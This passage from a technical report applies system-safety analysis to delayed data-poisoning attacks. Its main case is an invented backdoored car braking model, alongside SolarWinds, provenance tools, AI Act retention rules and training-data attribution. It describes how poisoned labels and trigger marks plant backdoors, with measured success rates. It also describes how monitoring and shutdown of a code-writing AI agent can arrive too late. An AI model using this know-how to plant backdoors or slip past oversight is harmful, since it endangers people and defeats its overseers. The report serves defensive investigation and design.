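*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) examines similar delays in a model of a generic company that develops advanced AI, where an AI agent writes changes to the company's own code. The model is based on public documents, so the findings illustrate what could go wrong but don't measure how often it does.

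The paper's STPA includes a safety and security team that can shut down a running copy of the agent. In one unsafe control action (UCA), the team gives this command only after the agent has produced harmful output. The paper attributes this to two kinds of delay. The team may see the need to act but have to wait for an internal decision procedure, or the warning may sit in a queue before it reaches the team. Either delay can make a valid command come too late to be of use, even if no component has broken.

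Carlucci and colleagues also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), a way to study how ordinary variation in people's work can add up to an accident. Reviewers are supposed to consider a risk score from the monitoring system when they decide whether to merge the agent's changes into the company's code. But monitoring happens after the agent's session has ended, so the score may arrive after the changes are merged. The label audit that reports in August has the same problem.

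The analyst can check for this defect by adding up the time needed to detect a problem, decide what to do, and act. The total must be shorter than the time until the harm. The label audit fails because it takes longer than the three months before installation. The carmaker could start the audit in March when the batch arrives, check a smaller sample, or postpone the installation.

Several other patterns in the study apply to dormant faults. Over time, the company may remove monitoring rules that have never caught a real problem, which seems reasonable when analysts are tired of false alarms. These could include a rule that would catch a backdoor, because such a rule catches nothing until the trigger appears. A new model can suddenly make monitoring outdated, because the company tuned the monitoring to the previous model. As the agent's code accumulates, it becomes part of the standard by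 which reviewers and tests judge later code, so the agent's consistent mistakes may start to look normal. Retraining a car's model on labels it produced itself could have the same effect.

The study also found that companies' published safety frameworks name somebody who can widen the use of a model, by allowing temporary deployment before an audit, but nobody who can narrow it. The companies may have such a person but not mention them in public documents. For the car, the analyst should check that the diagram contains the command "withdraw the model" as well as "approve the model", and that a named person can give the command to withdraw.

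FRAM assumes that people and systems do their best under imperfect conditions. Its patterns therefore don't cover an attacker who learns how long a review takes and finishes the attack within that time.

### Recording assumptions and watching for violations

Incidents appear only after the hazard has occurred at least once. Leveson and Thomas recommend looking for earlier signs, which they call assumption-based leading indicators. During development, engineers record what they assumed when they judged the system safe. During operation, somebody watches for evidence that an assumption is false, weakening or changing. The idea comes from a planning method that the research organisation RAND developed for the US Army in the late 1980s.

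The 2002 collision of two aircraft over Überlingen, Germany, shows what such checks could catch. Both the air traffic controller and an automatic collision-avoidance system could tell pilots how to avoid another aircraft. The designers assumed that pilots would obey the automatic system if the two disagreed, that airlines would train them to do so, and that two controllers would be on duty. According to Leveson and Thomas, the control centre had for some time not kept two controllers on duty at night, and one of the airlines had long failed to provide the training. Checking either assumption could have revealed the danger before the collision.

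Each indicator needs a record of the assumption, how and when somebody will check it, and what they will do if it fails. For the car, the records might look like this:

| Assumption during development | How and when to check it | Action if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Only the owner of a labelling account uses it | The labelling company reviews logins weekly and reports any misuse within a day | Quarantine every batch that the account touched, and stop the release of models trained on them |
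| The radar and the model agree about pedestrians close to the car | Cars report each disagreement | A person examines the images and looks for similar cases |
| Roads where the cars drive resemble the test scenes | The carmaker compares them before selling in a new country | Test the model on local scenes first |
| Nearly all owners install an update within 30 days | The fleet team counts model versions 30 days after each update | Contact the remaining owners or restrict the braking function |

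The new country is an example of what Leveson and Thomas call a signpost, an event that prompts a check. Signposts save work because nobody has to monitor every assumption all the time. The handbook also distinguishes actions that keep an assumption true, such as requiring a second login step for labellers, from preparations for its failure, such as keeping an older, trusted model ready to reinstall.

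Leveson and Thomas want the response written down in advance because people tend to explain away unwelcome signs. They describe a chemical company that in the 1970s had judged a catalyst inert. The catalyst's composition changed over the years, and two of the company's plants had explosions related to the catalyst. Despite these explosions, engineers designing a new plant still treated it as inert, and that plant later had a serious accident. Leveson and Thomas suggest that an independent group may need to monitor the indicators, since a project manager with a deadline has reasons to play them down.

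The MIT slides add that, without hard evidence, people's estimates of a risk tend to fall over time, partly because accidents come long after someone has relaxed the controls. A summer without crashes would lower the carmaker's estimate in this way, even though the model is poisoned. By August, the release manager may see the safe summer as proof that the label audit was unnecessary.

Leading indicators can miss deliberate attacks. Nobody can directly observe whether the assumption "nobody has tampered with the data" is true, so the analyst has to monitor something observable instead, such as account use. An attacker who knows what the carmaker monitors can avoid disturbing it.

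False reports can also hide the backdoor. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the radar mistakes a metal sign or a parked bicycle for a pedestrian in one relevant scene in 10,000, so that the fleet reports 2,000 disagreements a day. In 50 days it would produce 100,000 false reports and, on average, one report caused by the backdoor. An indicator based on the overall rate would not change noticeably. The carmaker would need a way to sort the reports, perhaps with a second model trained on labels from another company, before people could examine the most suspicious ones.

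### SolarWinds: ten months between the backdoor and the warning

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor and manage their computer networks. In 2020, attackers used Orion's updates to distribute a backdoor, now known as SUNBURST, to its customers. Although this was an attack on ordinary software rather than a machine learning system, it shows where feedback can be missing, because the attackers compromised Orion during development and it passed through release and into use with the backdoor in place.

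The attackers had entered the company long before. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2022), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, dates the breach to as early as January 2019 and says the US government attributed it to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service. SolarWinds needed time to establish how far back the intrusion went. In January 2021, its *New Findings From Our Investigation of SUNBURST* dated the earliest suspicious activity to September 2019. In May 2021, its *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* put the start of the attackers' access at least nine months before October 2019. During that time, the attackers used stolen credentials to study the company's development systems. The feedback missing at this stage was a warning that someone other than the credentials' owners was using them.

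The attackers then ran tests before they began inserting the backdoor on 20 February 2020. Cybersecurity Dive, summarising the company's first timeline, dates the first known test to 12 September 2019. The October 2019 release of Orion contained changes that appear to have been a test of whether the attackers could insert code.

The attackers left the stored source code unaltered and changed the program during the build, the automated step that turns source code into a finished product. A developer who reviewed the stored code would therefore have found nothing wrong. CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, an analysis by a security company that helped with the investigation, describes how the attackers' tool avoided causing build errors, which would have led developers to investigate. A build without errors was thus correct but misleading feedback. The developers lacked a comparison between the finished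 program and the one their source code should have produced.

SolarWinds digitally signed the altered program at release. FireEye's *Highly Evasive Attacker Leverages SolarWinds Supply Chain to Compromise Multiple Global Victims* (2020) reports that one file was signed on 24 March 2020. A valid signature shows who signed a file and that nobody has changed it since. The attackers had altered the program before it was signed, so customers trusted a compromised program because its signature was genuine. Nobody had checked the contents between the build and the signature.

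The backdoor did nothing for up to two weeks after installation, and then disguised its communications as normal Orion traffic. A customer who tried the update for a week before installing it widely would have seen no sign of the backdoor. The attackers also chose their targets. Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version, but SolarWinds estimates that the attackers hacked fewer than 100. A typical customer's lack of problems was therefore almost no evidence that the update was safe. Customers needed to watch for unexpected connections over a longer period to detect the backdoor.

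Some organizations that used Orion did notice something unusual. Schneier's *SolarWinds Detected Six Months Earlier* quotes a WIRED report that the US Justice Department saw unusual traffic in late May 2020 from a server running a trial version of Orion. The department brought in the security firm Mandiant and Microsoft, but the scale of the attack was not apparent. Holland & Knight (2024), a law firm, describes separate warnings to SolarWinds in 2020 from the US Trustee Program, which is part of the Justice Department, and the security company Palo Alto Networks. SolarWinds investigated the first case with the customer and two outside security companies, but it could not find the root cause of either.

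Feedback from use had therefore reached the developer, and experts had looked at it. But there was no route for tracing an unexplained incident at a customer back to the build system, and no way to connect one incident with the next. The search became harder in June 2020, when the attackers removed their code from SolarWinds' own systems. Anyone who inspected new builds after that would have found them clean, while customers were still running the old ones.

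SolarWinds learned of the attack on 12 December 2020, nearly ten months after the backdoor first entered its builds. Even after that, US agencies told GAO, sharing information among themselves was often slow and difficult, and differences in how much data each agency had kept limited the evidence they could collect.

A leading indicator might have helped much earlier. SolarWinds assumed that a finished program contained only what its source code called for. The October 2019 release violated that assumption four months before the attackers inserted the backdoor. Checking that release could have exposed them during their rehearsal, although the right assumption to check is easier to identify now than it would have been in 2019.

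SolarWinds has since begun building its software in three separate environments with different credentials and comparing the results. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to make the same change in all three. A carmaker could similarly train a model three times and might detect tampering with one of the training systems. The comparison would be less exact, because training usually involves random choices and the three models could differ slightly even without tampering. It would also not reveal the altered labels, because all three models would be trained on them.

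## Which records connect a poisoned training example to a hazard in the field?

When the car hits the pedestrian in September, the carmaker's STPA already contains a loss scenario in which false labels lead to a missing brake command. An investigator can learn from it that this could happen, but not whether it did. The labelling company may still have a list of every label each account changed in March, but the list contains nothing about brakes. The investigator needs both documents and a way to connect the changed labels to the missing brake command.

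### Analysis links and provenance records

Analysis links are STPA's trace links between losses, hazards, unsafe control actions (UCAs), loss scenarios and requirements. They show what could lead to what. Provenance records are evidence of what happened to a particular dataset or model.

| | Analysis links | Provenance records |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes them | Analysts, mostly before release | People and programs, as they do the work |
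| Example | False labels in a training batch can lead to a missing brake command | Account 118 changed 300 labels in batch 7 on 12 March |
| Usual defect | The analyst overlooked a cause | Somebody forgot, deleted or forged an entry |

An investigator who had only the provenance records would have to search through every label change and training run, with little reason to suspect one more than another. The analysis alone would give a list of possible causes, such as a dirty lens, too few night-time images or false labels, but no way to tell which one was responsible.

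The model version, identified by its hash, is the natural link between the poisoned example and the hazard. A hash is a short string computed from a file's contents. Changing one label in a dataset gives a completely different hash, and in practice two different files never share one. A name such as "braking model 4.2" is less reliable, because a developer can replace the file and keep the name.

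The investigator can use the hash of the model in the damaged car to follow the provenance records back to the training run, the dataset and the batches. If the STPA refers to the same hash, its links show which commands and hazards that model can affect. These connections are equally useful for tracing forward from a batch to the models trained on it. Suppose the labelling company discovers the misused account in May, and the carmaker has used the batch for two models, one for braking and one for reading parking signs. The provenance records identify both models, and the STPA links show which one to withdraw first.

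### How analysts store the links

The Eclipse Foundation's *STPA results schema*, part of its Trustable Software Framework, stores an analysis as eleven plain-text tables. Each loss, hazard, UCA or scenario is a row with its own identifier, and a link is a column that holds identifiers from another table. Every hazard must link to at least one loss. The UCA table has no column for hazards, so a reader has to find them in a separate table of control actions, in the row with the same action, type and context.

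Two of the schema's scenario types suit a delayed attack, one in which a controller receives an unsafe control input and one in which its feedback contains unsafe data. According to the schema, both "may result from another UCA", so an analyst could use the data team's approval of the batch to explain the braking software's missing command. However, a scenario has only one column for UCAs, meant for those the scenario could lead to. If the analyst enters the approval there too, the column won't show which UCA caused the other.

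The Object Management Group (OMG), a standards body, offers the Risk Analysis and Assessment Modeling Language (RAAML) for drawing such links as diagrams. OMG's *STPA-Sec* example analyzes a car's headlamps. Its hazards include a headlamp that stays off in the dark and one that creates a hidden channel for stealing data. In one UCA, the headlamp controller sends the switch-on command too late after a sudden drop in light.

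In the example's loss scenario, processing delays in the controller lead to this UCA. The factors behind the delays are bad weather that makes the light level change repeatedly and an attacker. The diagram represents the attacker with the entry "Impair Process Control" from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. It links both factors to the delays in the same way, so a reader can trace either one to the same hazard.

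The example is still a proposal. It is attached to *Revise STPA example documentation*, a request that Post (2026) filed for Ford in April 2026 and that was still open in early May. OMG's *RAAML* page lists version 1.2 of the language as a beta.

### Fields for a delayed attack

The headlamp example contains only things that exist while the car is in use: the driver, the surroundings, the headlamps and their controller, and other systems in the vehicle. The Eclipse schema could hold a development control structure, since any controller can be a row in its table of elements. But it has no fields for the phase in which a controller acts, the version of a dataset or model, or the period in which an entry is valid. An analyst could add them as follows:

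| New field | Where it goes | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Phase | Table of elements | Labelling, training, release or operation |
| Artifact version | Tables of interactions and scenarios | A link to the dataset or model concerned |
| Valid from, valid until | Tables of constraints, interactions and scenarios | The dates between which the entry describes the real system |
| Source UCA | Table of scenarios | The earlier unsafe action that leads to this scenario |

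The artifact field works best with another table that has a row for each dataset or model, listing its hash and the hashes of whatever it was made from. When developers retrain the model, the analyst adds a row for the new version and links the existing scenarios to it, without rewriting them.

An investigator in September needs the validity dates to see which controls were in force in March. Suppose the labelling company began to require a second login step in June. If the analyst updates the entry without dating the change, the STPA will describe a protection that didn't exist when the attacker used the account. A version-control system, which saves every earlier state of a file, only partly solves this, because it records when the analyst edited the entry, which could be weeks after the company changed its procedure.

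### What each provenance tool proves

Most provenance tools combine hashes with digital signatures. The maker of a file signs it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. A company that labels a dataset can hash every image and label file, put the hashes in a list called a manifest, and sign the manifest. Comparing two manifests shows which files differ.

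In-toto is a framework for recording a sequence of steps. The project's owner specifies the steps and who may carry out each one, and whoever carries out a step signs a record of the hashes of its inputs and outputs. A program then checks that each step started with what the previous step produced. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a set of requirements for building software. Its lowest level of protection requires a record of the build, the next requires the build platform to sign that record, and the third also requires the platform to keep the signing key out of reach of the builds it runs.

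A bill of materials lists the components in a product. CycloneDX and SPDX are standard formats for such lists, and both can describe models and datasets as well as ordinary software.

| Tool | What a successful check establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to the one somebody hashed earlier | Who made the file, and whether its labels are true |
| In-toto records | The authorised parties signed for each step, and the files match from one step to the next | Whether each party did its work honestly |
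| SLSA build record | The named platform reported making this file from these inputs | Whether the inputs were sound and the platform was secure |
| Model signature | The holder of the key signed these files, and nobody has changed them since | How the model behaves |
| Bill of materials | The list names certain components | Whether the list is complete and true |

SLSA was designed for ordinary software, but the same kind of record can cover training, with the dataset, the training program and its settings as inputs and the model as the output.

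A file with a valid signature can still be harmful, as the SolarWinds updates showed. If the carmaker signs the poisoned model in June, that signature will also be valid. Every row of the table could pass its check even though the model fails to detect pedestrians.

The checks are still useful because they narrow the search. If the model in the damaged car matches the signed one, nobody tampered with it after June. If the batch used in training matches the manifest the labelling company signed, the false labels were already in the batch when the company signed the manifest. The investigator can then concentrate on the labelling company's accounts in March.

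*A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) describes remaining gaps in this protection. Signing standards are not widely adopted, so many models reach users without an integrity check. Attackers can obtain signing keys, forge bills of materials, and alter provenance records to disguise poisoned data. An attacker who controls the automated system that builds and releases models could also change the test records so that a poisoned model appears to have passed.

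One defence is to send each hash, as soon as it is computed, to a log that allows new entries but no changes to old ones, preferably one run by another organisation. An attacker who alters the dataset in April then can't make it match the hash logged in March. This doesn't help if the labels were already false before the hash was computed, so the labelling platform should log each label change as it happens.

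Batzolis and colleagues also warn that overly detailed records can help attackers by revealing a company's infrastructure or product design. A carmaker could publish only the hashes and keep the details for investigators.

### Where the trace breaks

**Merged datasets.** Before training, developers usually combine batches of data, remove duplicates, resize images and divide the result into training and test sets. The merged dataset has a new hash, and an investigator can't recover the hashes of its sources from it. If the record lists only the twelve batches that went into the dataset, the investigator can't tell which of them contained a particular image. Each image therefore needs to keep an identifier for its batch, and each label needs to keep an identifier for the account that last changed it. When two companies have labelled the same image and the merging program keeps only one label,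 the record should also include the discarded label, because a disagreement between the two may be the only visible sign of tampering.

**Changes to the finished model.** A car's computer is small, so developers often compress a model by storing its parameters with fewer digits, a step called quantization. The compressed file has a different hash from the model the developers trained, and if they tested the larger version, their results don't cover the file installed in the cars. This is also a security problem because, according to Batzolis and colleagues, a model can appear harmless at full precision and behave differently once quantized. Averaging the parameters of several models can also carry a backdoor from one of them into the result. The release record should name the exact file installed in the cars and the files it came from, and someone should test the installed file.

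Many companies fine-tune a model that another developer trained, using their own data. The fine-tuned model has a new hash, and the company's records begin with the model it received. If the backdoor was already in that model, the investigator needs the original developer's records. Batzolis and colleagues find a similar gap even within one organisation, where no outside party checks that the provenance records are complete when a data team hands a dataset to model developers.

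The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a recent amendment to the AI Act, addresses this in part. If a company turns an existing AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. The provider can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The documentation also only has to be sufficient for assessing compliance, which may be far less than an investigator needs to trace one label.

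A labelling company may delete images to save money, because a contract requires it, or to comply with privacy law. The amended AI Act requires developers to delete certain sensitive personal data, such as data on health or ethnicity, once they have used it to correct a bias. If the company keeps the hashes, an investigator can use them to confirm that a copy found elsewhere is the same file, but cannot reconstruct a deleted image from them. The carmaker probably has its own copy of any batch it trained on. The original labels are harder to replace, because they may have existed only on the labelling platform.

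### How long the records have to last

Logs of who did what are often the first records to disappear. The AI Act sets minimum periods for some records of high-risk systems, but most of its rules for these systems don't apply yet:

| Record | Who keeps it | Minimum period | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation and quality management documents | Provider | 10 years after the system goes on the market or into service | December 2027 or August 2028 |
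| Logs that the system generates automatically | Provider, if it controls them | 6 months | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| The same logs | Deployer, the organisation using the system | 6 months | December 2027 or August 2028 |

The periods for providers come from the Act's text, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping* and *Article 19 Automatically generated logs*. The period for deployers comes from a summary by the appliedAI Institute. In July 2026, the European Union postponed the rules' starting dates to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. A system already on the market by its starting date is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

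According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, developers of general-purpose models, such as large language models, have had their own duties since August 2025, including technical documentation and a public summary of the training data. The summary describes broad sources, so it would not help anyone find 300 altered labels.

None of the periods in the table will apply to the car. The Act exempts cars, aircraft and trains from most of its rules, and the July amendment extended this exemption to machinery. When the EU writes new technical rules for cars, it has to take into account the Act's requirement for automatic logging, but not the retention periods, which are in a different part of the Act.

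Cars do fall under UN Regulation 155, which covers vehicle cybersecurity. As quoted by the Secure Controls Framework, it requires the approval authority to keep the documents submitted for approval available for at least 10 years after production of the vehicle type ends. That is long enough for almost any delayed attack, but the requirement covers only what the carmaker submitted, which is unlikely to include a labelling company's login records.

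For systems that the AI Act does cover, such as the hospital model that warns of sepsis, documents that describe the training data and how people labelled it must be kept for ten years, while logs of individual events must be kept for at least six months. The Act also requires the period for logs to suit the system's purpose, so a regulator could expect a hospital to keep them for longer. In the ninth year, a hospital that kept only to the minimum would still have the description of the labelling procedure, but no logs more than six months old.

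These logs also start too late to record how the training data was poisoned. The European Commission's *Article 12* page describes a requirement to record events automatically "over the lifetime of the system", so that people can trace how it functions. Such logs could show when a trigger appeared, but they would not normally show who changed a label before the system existed.

SolarWinds learned of the attack on its software nearly ten months after the backdoor first entered its builds. If the company had kept its logs for only six months, it would already have deleted those from the first affected builds.

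Batzolis and colleagues assigned 33 provisions from the AI Act, a US government framework and an international standard to stages of a model's life. Of the 11 that concern data and model development, 10 guide decisions, such as which data to use. All 22 that concern later stages require evidence, such as documents and logs. They acknowledge that the sorting involved judgement, but the result fits the retention rules. A carmaker that wants evidence from the labelling stage has to ask for it in the contract. A sensible retention period for labelling and training logs is as long as any car uses a model trained on the data, plus enough time to investigate a crash near the end of that use.

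### Why being used in training does not prove cause

Even if every record has survived, and the records show that the 300 altered labels were in the dataset used to train the car's model, they don't prove that the labels made the model miss the pedestrian. A model trained without the altered labels might have missed the same person.

In ordinary software, an investigator can often find the line of code that caused a failure, but a trained model has no parameter that comes from a single batch of training data. Each example slightly changes many parameters, and later examples change them again. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes the effect of a single example as spread thinly across a vast number of parameters.

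Training-data attribution is the attempt to estimate which examples were responsible for a model's behaviour. Its basic idea is a comparison with a model that doesn't exist. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, define the influence of example *k* on a behaviour *B* as:

influence of *k* = E[B(model after a change to *k*) − B(actual model)]

E is the average over the random choices in training. For the crash, B could be how strongly the model indicates a pedestrian in the image the car recorded, and the change could be removing one example from the dataset and retraining. If B rises, the example had helped to hide the pedestrian.

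The definition requires three choices: which behaviour to measure, what to change about the example, and how to obtain the changed model. Li and colleagues tested how much these choices matter, using a model that sorted small pictures of clothing and was simple enough for exact calculation. Different choices could produce very different rankings of the training examples, even with no calculation error. For instance, removing an example produced a different ranking from giving it more weight. Two attribution methods can therefore disagree because they measure different things.

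Retraining the model for every example would take far too much computation with a million images, so practical methods use shortcuts. One method, TracIn, uses copies of the model saved at several points during training. For each copy, it calculates the direction in which a training example pushed the parameters and compares this with the direction that would change the behaviour in question. An investigator can use TracIn only if the developers kept those copies, so the copies belong in the provenance records too.

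A backdoor can also be hard to trace to any single training example. If an investigator removed one of the 250 poisoned documents in the experiments by Souly and colleagues and retrained the model, the other 249 would probably still plant the backdoor, so each document's individual influence could be close to zero. The investigator therefore has to examine suspicious examples as a group, and can use provenance records to choose the group, for example all the labels changed by one account.

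### What attribution could do by 2026

The 2025 paper tested attribution on backdoors in three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The researchers mixed a small set of poisoned examples into harmless ones and fine-tuned the models on the mixture. The backdoors then worked in more than 99 percent of tests. Each attribution method had to rank the training examples by their influence on a triggered response.

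On average, fewer than 10 of the 100 examples that existing methods ranked highest were poisoned. With the researchers' own method, RepT, almost all of the top 100 were poisoned on every model. RepT ranks training examples by how closely they resemble the triggered response in both the model's internal activity at the end of the prompt and the way this activity would have to change to produce the first word of the response. It doesn't compare changes to parameters.

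However, resemblance can mislead investigators, as the same research group showed in its 2026 paper. The group trained a language model on science questions and planted a backdoor that activated only when a trigger appeared in a certain context. Other training examples contained the trigger in a harmless context and had correct answers. A simpler method, which compared only the model's internal activity, picked these harmless examples about twice as often as random selection did, so an investigator who relied on it could accuse the wrong labeller.

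TracIn did much better, but only with the right measure of behaviour:

| What TracIn measured | Share of poisoned examples among the top-ranked 5 percent |
|---|---|
| How strongly the model favoured the attacker's answer | 95% |
| Average error over the whole response | 57% |
| Average error over the explanation only | 12% |
| Random selection, for comparison | 11% |

TracIn was among the methods that failed in 2025. The choice of measure may partly explain the difference in results, although the models and data also differed. Three other methods performed poorly in 2026 on every measure the researchers used.

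The researchers then tested whether the examples TracIn had found caused the backdoor by removing the top-ranked tenth of the training data and retraining the model. The backdoor's success rate fell from 81 percent to about 5 percent, with little effect on ordinary questions. This is much stronger evidence of cause than a ranking, because it shows what happens without those examples.

The paper's test with images is closer to the case of the car. The researchers gave a fifth of 45,000 small photographs wrong labels and used 5,000 correctly labelled ones as a reference. With the best measure, 83 percent of the photographs that TracIn ranked in the most harmful tenth had wrong labels, compared with 54 percent with the usual measure. The measure that worked best for TracIn made another method's results worse, so an investigator can't rely on one measure for every case.

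All these tests were easier than the carmaker's problem. Judging by the results of random selection, about one training example in ten was poisoned in the backdoor test of 2026, whereas the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues planted made up less than two parts in a million of the largest dataset. The wrong image labels were random, but an attacker would choose them carefully. The methods also need an example of the bad behaviour to start from, and the carmaker had none before the crash.

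A high score also doesn't guarantee that changing the data will change the model. According to *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026), recent studies of language models found that influence estimates can correspond only weakly to the effect of removing or reweighting the examples. The paper also describes an attack that uses influence estimates to choose which existing training examples to alter. So far, this attack has worked reliably only on image models, the kind the car uses.

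The carmaker's best test is therefore to retrain the model without the suspected batch. Because training involves random choices, it should train several models this way and the same number with the batch included. It should also train models that leave out a sound batch of the same size instead, since a model can change just from having less data. If only the models trained on the suspected batch miss the marked pedestrian, the batch is very probably the cause. The test is affordable for a car's model but could cost far too much for the largest language models. It also requires the dataset, the training program and its settings, so the carmaker must have kept all three.

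If the labelling company and the carmaker go to court over the crash, either could misuse attribution. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that somebody acting in bad faith could try several methods and present only the one that supports their claim. The companies can make this harder by naming the method and the retraining test in their contract, before either knows whom the result would favour.

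## What does a complete analysis look like for one poisoned braking system?

This analysis follows the car case from the labelling account to the crash. The case is invented, and its dates, also invented, replace the looser ones used so far. On 3 March, somebody logs in to a labeller's account at the labelling company and alters 300 of the 600,000 images in the carmaker's order. On 20 March, the carmaker's data team approves the dataset and freezes it, after which nobody may change it. The release manager approves a model trained on it on 2 May, and the fleet team installs the model in 40,000 cars on 15 June. Automatic braking first fails on 9 September, 190 days after the alteration.

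In each image, the attacker pastes a mark, a yellow disc with a black ring, beside a pedestrian and deletes the box that records the pedestrian's position for the training program. Deleting boxes alone would not plant this backdoor, because the model can associate the mark with an empty road only if the mark is in the training images. The account can make both changes because the labelling platform lets labellers blur faces and save the edited images.

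### Loss, hazard and constraints

Leveson and Thomas obtain a constraint by turning a hazard into its opposite. They also allow a constraint on what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway. For the car, this gives four entries:

- L-1: A person dies or is injured.
- H-1: The car comes too close to a pedestrian [L-1].
- SC-1: The car must keep a safe distance from pedestrians [H-1].
- SC-2: If one car comes too close to a pedestrian, the carmaker must find the cause and keep its other cars from doing the same [H-1].

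SC-2 is the reason to keep traceable records. Without it, the analysis would end at the first crash, even though 39,999 other cars use the same model.

### The two control structures

Like the braking example in *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, this analysis covers development as well as operation, but it also includes the labelling company.

| Phase | Controller | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
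| Development | Labeller | Draw, change or delete a box; blur a face | Corrections from a reviewer |
| Development | Labelling manager | Open or suspend an account; send a batch to the carmaker | Weekly login report; labellers' error rates |
| Development | Data team | Order, accept or reject a batch; approve a dataset | Delivery note; check of a sample of images |
| Development | Developers | Choose training settings; start training; submit a model | Errors during training; score on test images |
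| Development | Release manager | Approve, refuse or withdraw a model | Test report |
| Operation | Fleet team | Install a model; restore an earlier one; switch off automatic braking | Count of installed versions; crash reports; complaints |
| Operation | Driver | Brake; steer | View of the road; warnings |
| Operation | Braking software | Apply or release the brakes | Objects reported by the vision model; distances from the radar; wheel speed |

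The data team controls the labelling manager through the contract, and the labelling manager controls the labellers. The release manager controls the developers by accepting or refusing their models. In operation, the fleet team and the driver both have authority over the braking software, which controls the brakes. The vision model has no row of its own because it gives no commands.

The release manager passes the approved model and its test report to the fleet team. The fleet team sends crash reports and recorded images back to the developers. The table also shows a gap, even before the analysis considers any attack. The login report stops at the labelling manager, so the release manager can't learn that somebody has misused an account.

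### Four unsafe control actions and one handoff constraint

The handoff constraint HC-1 has so far limited only false labels. This attack also changes the pictures, so the constraint needs another condition:

HC-1: The training images of any model released to cars must show what the cameras recorded, apart from blurred faces, and the number of pedestrians without a correct box must stay below an agreed limit in each kind of scene [H-1].

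The limit on missing boxes would be hard to enforce here. If labellers overlook one pedestrian in a hundred, a dataset of this size contains thousands of missing boxes, and 300 more will not stand out. All 300 altered images also violate the condition on the images, which is easier to check because the carmaker supplied the images and still has the originals.

| Identifier | Unsafe control action | Type |
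|---|---|---|
| UCA-1 | The labelling manager does not suspend an account while somebody other than its owner is changing images with it [HC-1] | Not given |
| UCA-2 | The data team approves a dataset for the braking model when images in it differ from what the cameras recorded and pedestrians in them lack boxes [HC-1] | Given |
| UCA-3 | The release manager approves a model for cars when its training data violate HC-1 [HC-1] | Given |
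| UCA-4 | The braking software does not give the brake command while the car is closing in on a pedestrian [H-1] | Not given |

The development entries reach H-1 through HC-1, and UCA-4 links to H-1 directly.

### The loss scenario

According to Leveson and Thomas, the most common mistake at this step is to list single factors, such as "stolen password" or "small sample". A list of this kind can hide how the factors combine. The analyst therefore writes a connected account that gives a reason for every unsafe command:

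*Scenario 1 for UCA-4.* Somebody with a stolen password alters 300 images through account 52. The labelling manager does not suspend the account [UCA-1], because the weekly report counts logins without showing where they came from. The data team approves the dataset [UCA-2], because its sample of 600 images includes none of the altered ones. Developers train the vision model on the dataset, and it learns to leave out pedestrians near the mark. The release manager approves the model [UCA-3], because no test image contains the mark. The fleet team installs the model, which violates HC-1.

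On the evening of 8 September, the attacker sticks the mark on the back of a van parked beside a crossing. The next morning, a pedestrian steps out beside the van. The model reports the van but no pedestrian, so the braking software registers a clear road. The radar detects the pedestrian, but the software uses the radar only to measure the distance to objects the model reports. The software gives no brake command [UCA-4], and the driver reacts too late. The car comes too close to the pedestrian [H-1] and injures them [L-1].

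Each "because" identifies something the companies can change. The data team, for example, was likely to miss the altered images, since a random sample of 600 would include none of the 300 about three times in four. A sample of 6,000 would contain about three of them, but it could also contain about 60 ordinary mistakes, given the honest error rate of one in a hundred.

The restriction on the radar is independent of the attack. The software would also have ignored the radar if a dirty lens had kept the model from reporting the pedestrian.

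### Could 300 altered images do this?

An STPA scenario doesn't have to be likely, but it should be possible. Researchers have demonstrated most parts of this one separately.

In the best-known early experiment with a mark on the street, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (*BadNets*, 2017) planted backdoors in a detector for US traffic signs by adding falsely labeled training images of signs with stickers. The detector then classified more than 90 percent of stickered stop signs as speed-limit signs. On ordinary signs, the version triggered by a yellow square was 89.3 percent accurate, compared with 90.0 percent for a detector without a backdoor, so a normal test would not have exposed it. When the researchers put a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, the detector classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95 percent confidence.

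The attacker in that experiment was whoever trained the model, and could change the training settings until the backdoor worked. A labeller can't do this. Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, measured how much the difference matters. They tried to make traffic signs with a blue square on them vanish from a detector's output, an attack that *ODPure* (2026) calls object disappearance. One version of the attack only removed the boxes from the training data, as the invented attacker does. Another also changed the training program so that it penalised the model for recognising a marked sign. The table shows how often each attack worked on photographs of real signs with real marks:

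| Detector | Attacker changes only the data | Attacker also changes the training program |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.5% | 62% |
| FCOS | 15% | 60% |
| YOLOv5 | 36% | 66% |
| DINO | 70% | 85% |

Whether the invented attack works could therefore depend mainly on which detector the carmaker has chosen, and the attacker may not know which one it is. Poisoning more of the data either still failed to produce the backdoor or made the detector noticeably worse on ordinary images.

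The results also explain why the attacker deletes the boxes instead of changing "pedestrian" to "bicycle". When Dunnett and colleagues tested an attack that changed sign labels, Faster R-CNN usually detected the false sign but still detected the true one 86 percent of the time. A car that receives both "bicycle" and "pedestrian" for the same spot will probably brake.

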